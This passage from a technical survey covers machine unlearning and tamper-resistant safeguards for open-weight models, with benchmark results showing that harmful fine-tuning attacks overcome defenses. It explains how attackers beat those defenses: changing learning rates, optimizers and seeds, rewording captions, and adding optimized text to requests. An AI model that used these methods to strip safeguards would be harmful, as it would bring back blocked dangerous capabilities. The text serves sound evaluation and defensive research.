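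Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output. Both models have the same $g_i$ because their outputs are the same. The matrices $\Phi_A$ and $\Phi_B$ have one row of features for each example, so $\Phi_A\Phi_A^\top$ contains the dot product of model A's features for every pair of examples.

A training step on example $i$ changes the output for example $j$ in proportion to the dot product of their features, $\phi_i \cdot \phi_j$. If two examples have similar features, training the model on one also changes its answer to the other.

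For example, suppose model A encodes two examples as $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, while model B encodes both as $(1, 0)$. Both heads are $(1, 1)$, so both models output 1 for each example. A training step on the first example adds 0.5 to the first entry of each head. Model A now outputs 1.5 and 1, while model B outputs 1.5 and 1.5. Their outputs on the second example now differ, although no test of outputs on these two examples could have distinguished the models before the update.

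The proposition adds up the disagreement over separate updates on every example, so any one update may show no disagreement. It also covers only the head. Still, it fits Lee and colleagues' finding that models with nearly the same outputs relearned Korean at very different speeds when the whole model was fine-tuned.

### When deletion requires new features

Unlearning can require adding something to a model, as well as removing something, to match a model retrained without the deleted data. Dolgova and colleagues constructed a case where deleting an arbitrarily small share of the data makes the retrained model learn a feature that the original never had.

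Suppose the share is 1 percent. Every example contains an easy clue that always agrees with the label. It also contains two other numbers that predict the label only in combination, through the sign of their product. In the 99 percent of examples that stay, the product agrees with the label. In the 1 percent to be deleted, it points the wrong way, but the numbers are about ten times larger, which makes their product about a hundred times larger. The two effects cancel exactly:

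$$0.99 \times 0.01 \;-\; 0.01 \times 0.99 = 0 .$$

A model trained on all the data gains nothing from learning the product, so it relies on the easy clue. Once the 1 percent is gone, the product becomes useful, and a model retrained for long enough relies on it so heavily that the easy clue hardly matters.

An unlearning method that starts from the original model has to build this new feature. Giving the deleted examples random labels doesn't work, even when combined with training on the retain set. In this example, it leaves the easy clue about 50 times as strong as the product. Gradient ascent reaches the right balance, but in some versions of the problem it takes nearly as long as retraining.

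The exact cancellation makes this case artificial, so it shows only that deletion can have this effect. Experiments with real pictures suggest that milder versions are common. Dolgova and colleagues trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes in 20 groups, then retrained without one class from each group. This made some features disappear and others appear, in roughly equal measure.

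### Transfer to a new task

To test whether missing features affect later users, Dolgova and colleagues froze each classifier's features and trained a new head on Flowers-102, a dataset of flower photographs in 102 categories. They also measured how many of the retrained model's features each unlearned model lacked on flower images, giving more weight to stronger features. A score of 0 means every feature of the retrained model has a close match in the unlearned model.

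| Model | Missing features | Accuracy on flowers |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.000 | 90.29% |
| Original | 0.049 | 89.71% |
| Influence unlearning | 0.050 | 89.69% |
| Representation unlearning | 0.079 | 85.61% |
| Local teacher distillation | 0.099 | 85.49% |
| SalUn | 0.134 | 80.40% |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 0.139 | 79.62% |
| NegGrad+ | 0.144 | 84.44% |
| AMUN | 0.151 | 78.00% |
| Random labels | 0.160 | 75.46% |

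Most of these methods do well on the usual tests of unlearning, but the worst lowered a later user's accuracy by almost 15 points. The unlearning methods caused this drop, not the loss of the deleted pictures, because the model retrained without those pictures did slightly better than the original.

Accuracy usually falls as a model loses more features, but not always. NegGrad+, which combines gradient ascent with training on the retain set, was missing slightly more features than SalUn or plain fine-tuning but still scored 4 to 5 points higher. The measure may give too much weight to features that don't help with the flower task. It also ignores differences in strength once two features match. A developer could use it to find models that need a closer look, but it can't replace testing models on the new task.

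The unlearning method that worked best for later users also changed the features least. This method, influence unlearning, estimates how the weights would differ without the deleted data, and it left the features almost identical to the original model's. When Dolgova and colleagues trained new heads on the retain set and half of the deleted pictures, the unlearned model behaved like the original, whose features make the deleted classes easy to recover. The retrained model avoids this trade-off between usefulness and removal because it never learned from the deleted pictures and also transfers best.

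To check that missing features caused the loss, the researchers added the features that SalUn's models lacked back into the representations and trained a new head on flowers. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, while adding random features did not. The same was true for a collection of pet photographs.

These results come from experiments on small image classifiers in which the user trains only the head. A user who fine-tuned every layer could rebuild some of the missing features, but would need more data and computing time. An auditor also needs retrained models to know which features are missing. Dolgova and colleagues trained 20 for their main experiment.

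### Good scores and poor adaptability in language models

Ordinary pretraining of language models can also reduce adaptability while test scores rise. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, saved at different points in pretraining. The version trained on 3 trillion tokens scored higher than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. But after both were fine-tuned to follow instructions, the longer-trained version did up to 3 percent worse on a test of instruction following and about 2 percent worse on ARC. It was roughly level with a version trained on half as many tokens.

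Springer and colleagues attribute this to models becoming more sensitive to changes in their weights as pretraining continues. They pretrained much smaller models for different lengths of time and added random noise of the same size to their weights. The longer-trained models lost more of what they had learned. They also lost more when fine-tuned at a fixed learning rate. A lower rate protects old abilities but can leave the model worse at the new task. The researchers didn't find the problem in OLMo-7B, which has seven times as many parameters as OLMo-1B, when it was pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

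The number of tokens may not be the main cause. Developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of pretraining, and Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, found that this makes a model's predictions more sensitive to small changes in its weights. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuning began to erase much more of the model's earlier ability at exactly the point in pretraining where the learning rate dropped, though they say this evidence is correlational. The drop probably doesn't explain everything, because Springer and colleagues lowered the rate to zero for all their small models and the longer-trained ones were still more fragile.

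In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with and without lowering the learning rate, then searched for the best fine-tuning learning rate for each. The table compares the models pretrained at a constant rate with the best of the others.

| Parameters | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
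| 1 billion | 1.7 points lower | 0.3 points higher |
| 8 billion | 0.8 points lower | 1.1 points higher |

The differences are small, but a developer who chose between these models by their scores at release would have picked the worse one for users who fine-tune.

None of these models had protection against harmful fine-tuning, but the results matter here because some protections, such as SpecDef, deliberately make a model more sensitive to changes in its weights. Teaching such a model a new task might make it worse at others, and testing only the new task would miss this loss.

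### What to measure

A test of permitted fine-tuning can show whether protection interferes with learning only if the task helps the unprotected model. When Li, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless economics texts, the sealed Llama-3.2-3B improved from 60.9 to 63.6 percent on economics exam questions and nearly caught up with the unsealed one. Qwen3.5-2B got worse at the exam with or without sealing, although its loss fell.

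A developer who wants to know the full cost of a protection should take these measurements on the version that will be released:

1. **General ability.** Use several exams and report each score. Count answers in the wrong format separately from wrong answers.
2. **Neighboring knowledge.** List the topics that should survive before applying the protection. Test them at several distances from the blocked subject, with questions that played no part in training, and include unrelated topics for comparison.
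3. **Unavoidable loss.** Where the budget allows, compare with a model that never saw the blocked material.
4. **Permitted fine-tuning.** Count the tokens that the original and protected models need to reach the same level on new tasks, with a separate search for the best learning rate for each. Choose tasks that the original model can learn, including at least one close to the blocked subject.
5. **Old abilities after fine-tuning.** Repeat the general and neighboring tests once the model has learned the new task.
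6. **Resistance after fine-tuning.** Repeat the attack as well, because permitted training may weaken the protection.

The next table shows which of the three main drawbacks researchers have measured for each method. A dash means that the experiments in the earlier sections gave no figure for that drawback.

| Method | General ability | Neighboring knowledge | Permitted fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
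| RMU | MMLU | College biology, virology | – |
| CIR | WikiText, MMLU | – | – |
| RepSelect | Wikipedia text, MMLU | – | – |
| UNDO | MMLU | Addition and subtraction | – |
| Weight Distortion | Image classification | – | – |
| MLAC | Classifying professions | – | The same task |
| SOPHON | Original image task | – | – |
| TAR | MMLU | Tested by Rinberg and colleagues | Economics |
| CTRAP | – | – | Film reviews, news, math |
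| SEAM | Four general tests | – | Four tasks, sensitive-sounding prompts |
| Condition-number immunization | ImageNet | – | – |
| BECON | MMLU and three other tests | – | Film reviews, news, math |
| Gradient sealing | Combined score | – | Economics |
| SpecDef | Four general tests | – | Training diverges |
| Document filtering | Several general tests | – | – |
| Token filtering | Other subjects | Biology | Refusing health questions |
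| Selective Gradient Masking | Other Wikipedia text | Medicine, chemistry, environment | – |
| DETER | General subjects | Biology | – |

Only TAR and token filtering have an entry in every column. Neither method's result for permitted fine-tuning measures how much more it would cost a biologist to fine-tune a protected model on permitted biology.

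## Testing the protection under conditions it was not trained for

Developers of tamper-resistant models often report that their safeguards survive thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. But when outside researchers attack such models, the best defenses last only several hundred steps, according to a review by Casper and colleagues that Hossain cites in *TamperBench*.

One reason to test a protection under conditions it was not trained for is that the attacker acts after the developer. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) points out that the developer has to settle on a defense before release, while the attacker sees the released weights and then picks the data, the settings and the length of training. The developer can test only a few of the possible attacks. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* notes that the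 worst behavior a tester finds with prompts is only a lower bound on the worst the model can do. In the same way, a successful fine-tuning attack proves that a safeguard can fail, but an unsuccessful one rules out only that attack.

A defense may fail a new test because it was fitted to the attack its developer used in training, or because it slowed harmful learning in general but not enough to stop a stronger attacker. To tell these apart, a tester can change one condition at a time and make the same change when attacking the unprotected model.

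### Changing one condition at a time

In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four immunization methods under conditions they were not trained for. This is a different group from the makers of WMDP and of gradient sealing. IMMA and MIMA try to stop image generators from learning to imitate an artist's style, and MIMA covers several artists at once. CondNum is Zheng and colleagues' condition-number method for image classifiers. CLAMP is designed to withstand thousands of fine-tuning steps and applies to image generators, classifiers and language models.

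Let $U$ be a model's performance on the harmful task after the attacker has fine-tuned it. The remaining protection is

$$100 \times \frac{U_{\text{original}} - U_{\text{immunized}}}{U_{\text{original}}} .$$

Zero means no protection, and a negative number means the immunized model learned the harmful task better than the original did. For style imitation, the table gives averages over five artists for IMMA and CLAMP and over four groups of artists for MIMA. A dash marks a combination that wasn't tested.

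| What changed | IMMA | CLAMP | MIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.0 | 29.5 | 20.8 |
| Attacker's pictures | 13.3 | 21.3 | – |
| Attacker's captions | 9.1 | 23.6 | 8.2 |
| Learning rate | 3.5 | 9.2 | −5.3 |
| Starting weights | 8.1 | 9.6 | – |

The pictures from the immunized models visibly missed the artist's style, even though the first row may look low. In the last row, the attacker rescaled some of the weights without changing the model's outputs. The new learning rate hardly affected how well the original models for IMMA and CLAMP learned, so nearly all of the lost protection came from the immunized models learning better.

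CondNum also lost most of its protection. Its average protection across four image-recognition tasks fell from 16.7 to 4.6 when the attacker used a different optimizer, and to about 6 when the attacker altered the pictures slightly, using changes calculated from the immunized model. Because a defender often won't have the real harmful dataset, Li and colleagues also tested immunizing the classifier on computer-generated pictures of the same classes while the attacker used real ones. Average protection on three tasks fell from 20.7 to 2.7.

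They attribute these losses to overfitting: the methods work mainly against the attack used to build them. The evidence for this is strong for captions. IMMA had made the generator's caption-reading layers amplify the protected artist's name 58 to 111 times, compared with 11 to 15 times for other artists' names. The new captions described the style without naming the artist, so they avoided much of the defense.

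Overfitting explains the learning-rate results less well. If the new rate defeated the defense only because it was unfamiliar, immunizing the model with that rate should have helped. When Li and colleagues tried this with a smaller change in the rate than the one in the table, average protection fell from 6.8 to 6.0 for IMMA and from 20.6 to 14.7 for CLAMP. These methods may only slow learning by a limited amount, which a different rate can make up for.

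Some protection remained. CLAMP still scored 23.8 for one artist, Kelly McKernan, after the change in learning rate, down from 37.2. CondNum scored 26.6 on a vehicle-recognition task when the attacker altered the pictures, down from 35.6. But changing the optimizer on the same task reduced its score to 10.1, so protection that survives one change may not survive another.

The language-model results depend even more on the attack. Li and colleagues took three small models protected with CLAMP and fine-tuned them on harmful requests and answers. In one case, protection was about 80 percent under the expected attack, 44 percent when the attacker added random text to the requests, and slightly below zero when the attacker optimized the added text against the protected model.

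The figure of 80 percent came from a weak test. A defense can look excellent when the attack barely works on an unprotected model, as it did here. After the expected attack, the protected model gave harmful answers 1.2 percent of the time, and the 80 percent figure implies that the unprotected model did so only about 6 percent of the time. With the optimized text, both models gave harmful answers in well over half of cases.

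### Harmfulness and usefulness together

TamperBench, released in February 2026, covers more kinds of attack. Hossain tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters against nine attacks. Six fine-tune the model on harmful data, two fine-tune it on harmless data, and one changes the model's representations while it runs. For each pair of model and attack, an automated search tried 40 combinations of settings.

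StrongREJECT measures harmfulness by scoring each response from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly it helps with a harmful request. The search kept the most harmful version of the model that had lost no more than 10 percent of its score on MMLU-Pro, the general exam described earlier. Without this limit, the search could choose models too damaged to be much use to an attacker. When the search selected only for harmfulness, for instance, Qwen3-8B's exam score fell from 59 to 18 percent.

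Every model had at least one attack that raised its harmfulness above 0.74. Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had already protected. Of these, TAR had the lowest worst-case harmfulness, at 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the unprotected model. CRL, a variant of Circuit Breakers, came next at 0.87, and the other three showed no clear improvement.

The ranking of the defenses changes when the model's usefulness is also considered. CRL left the exam score about the same, while TAR caused the drop from 45 to 18 percent described earlier. A developer would therefore be choosing between CRL, which did almost nothing against malicious attacks, and TAR, which gave a modest improvement but cut the exam score by more than half.

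Hossain then applied seven defenses from scratch to three models, with the settings their designers recommended:

| Defense | Average harmfulness after malicious attacks | Effect on usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL, T-Vaccine | 0.70 or higher | On the Llama models, exam scores fell from 38–46 percent to 7–9 percent |
| TAR | 0.79 instead of 0.85 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, no improvement on the other two | Varied with the settings |
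| Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune, SDD | Within 0.04 of no defense on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B | Varied with the defense |

CTRL and T-Vaccine left the Llama models scoring no better than guessing, so the attacker had little general ability to preserve. The 10 percent limit is relative to the score before the attack, so it is a weak check on models this damaged. A high harmfulness score for one of them is less worrying than the same score for a capable model, but a developer would be unlikely to want to release such a damaged model.

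Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, reached a similar verdict on TAR with a different measure. They fine-tuned 11 models on hazardous biology and related data for 500 steps, tested them every 100 steps, and averaged

$$\text{safety} \times \text{capability}$$

over the run. Safety is the share of WMDP biology questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. TAR came last with 0.145, while an unprotected Llama 3.1 model scored 0.316.

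TAR's average safety was 0.917, which means it answered only about 8 percent of the biology questions correctly. Guessing would give 25 percent, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. Its average capability was only 0.144. This measure penalizes methods designed to ruin a model under attack, because it counts the ruin as a failure even when it affects only the attacker. TAR's low ranking still seems fair, since Hossain found the damage before any attack.

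TamperBench tested whether models keep refusing harmful requests. It didn't test methods that remove knowledge, such as data filtering, so its ranking doesn't apply to them. Its main tests covered only fairly small models, although a few trials on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results.

### Careless users and determined attackers

Defenders can reply that a safeguard doesn't have to stop everyone. If it makes harmful fine-tuning more difficult, it may still stop people who are careless or have few resources. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) showed that two such defenses were fragile, but they accept that these methods may sometimes make attacks harder.

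Rosati and colleagues distinguish two situations that help in judging this reply. In the safety regime, the danger is that someone fine-tuning a model for an ordinary purpose accidentally weakens its safeguards. In the security regime, an adversary is trying to remove the safeguards, with whatever skill and money they have.

Some evidence from the safety regime supports the reply. After harmless fine-tuning in TamperBench, average harmfulness was 0.26 with CRL and 0.35 without it. Hossain tuned two defenses, Booster and a version of TAR, against a weaker attack that resembles an accident, with at most 64 training steps and only 2 percent harmful data. Booster lowered harmfulness after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. The version of TAR lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These gains persisted when Hossain searched for new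 attack settings within the same limits.

Even so, tuned Booster lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on the general exam by 8 points, which is a large loss in exchange for preventing accidents. A well-meaning user can also take precautions that an attacker wouldn't, such as adding safety examples to the training data or testing the model's refusals afterward. A built-in defense is most useful for users who don't take these precautions, but it has to let their ordinary fine-tuning succeed, and SpecDef doesn't.

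In the security regime, the same tuned defenses left harmfulness at 0.82 or higher under full-strength fine-tuning. Making an attack more expensive deters only people with little skill or money, as Rosati and colleagues concluded about SpecDef, a defense that an attacker can undo by enlarging the model.

Making a blocked capability harder to restore also protects less than it seems to, because only one person has to succeed. That person can upload the restored model, and people who could never have carried out the attack can then download it. The added difficulty may delay the first restored copy, which could be valuable, but a developer who relies on that delay should estimate it for the most capable attacker likely to share the model.

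### What a fair test needs

Qi and colleagues compare a good security claim to the rating on a safe. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, not that nobody can open it. A claim about a model should likewise specify which attacks it covers, and testers should search thoroughly for successful attacks within those limits.

That search has to include several random seeds, which determine things like the order of the training data. RepNoise originally seemed to keep a model refusing more than 90 percent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples, but the original test always used the examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled them, ran the attack five times with otherwise almost the same setup, and found that the defense could fail. Changing the seed was also enough to break TAR. Using a different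 training program, slightly changing the settings, or rewording the template for the test questions could also overturn the original results.

An attacker can repeat a run with different seeds and keep the best model. If each run has an independent 20 percent chance of success, the probability that at least one of five runs will succeed is $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67 percent. Evaluators should therefore report the worst result for the defender and the number of attempts, as well as the average over seeds.

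The tester should tune the learning rate separately for each model, and also the optimizer if the claim covers the choice of optimizer. SOPHON, for example, looked far stronger with the standard optimizer than with two others. The attack also has to work well on the unprotected model, or the comparison can be misleading, as it was with CLAMP.

The attacker should have harmful examples that the defender never saw, preferably from another source and in another format. The filtered model that withstood 10,000 steps of training on scientific documents learned much faster when trained on test questions. The final test should also include attacks that were not used to choose the defense's settings. Otherwise the developer may fit the defense to the test. Hossain's tuned version of Booster did well against the weak attack but badly against the strong one.

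Training should continue well past the point where the defense first appears to hold. Zloczower and colleagues applied six defenses to four models and fine-tuned each on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes, at three learning rates. All 72 protected models ended more harmful than they began, but the smallest increase was only 0.022 on the StrongREJECT scale, so the comparison with unprotected models is more informative. At the highest learning rate, the six protected versions of Llama-3.1-8B finished between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the unprotected model.

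Testing the models' usefulness during fine-tuning showed whether the traps had worked. CTRAP, which should make a model collapse under harmful fine-tuning, left Zephyr-7B with 50.1 percent accuracy on general tests at the highest rate, down from 57.4, while its harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521, so the attacker got a harmful model that still worked. Another defense, VAA, kept Zephyr's harmfulness below 0.07 throughout, but the protected model started with a general score of 42.5 percent, compared with 66.4 for the unprotected one. Each run used a single seed, so VAA's success needs repeating, ideally with a longer attack.

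A tester should give harmless tasks and the attack the same number of trials, the same limit on training and several seeds each, and should repeat all of this on the unprotected model. If the tester tries 40 combinations of settings for the attack and only one for a harmless task, the defense may seem to hurt legitimate users more than it does. If the imbalance is reversed, the defense will seem safer and more selective than it is. TamperBench includes harmless fine-tuning, but it searches for the settings that most damage the safeguards, not the ones that best teach the new task. It can therefore show that a defense fails under ordinary use, but not how easily legitimate users can still adapt the model.
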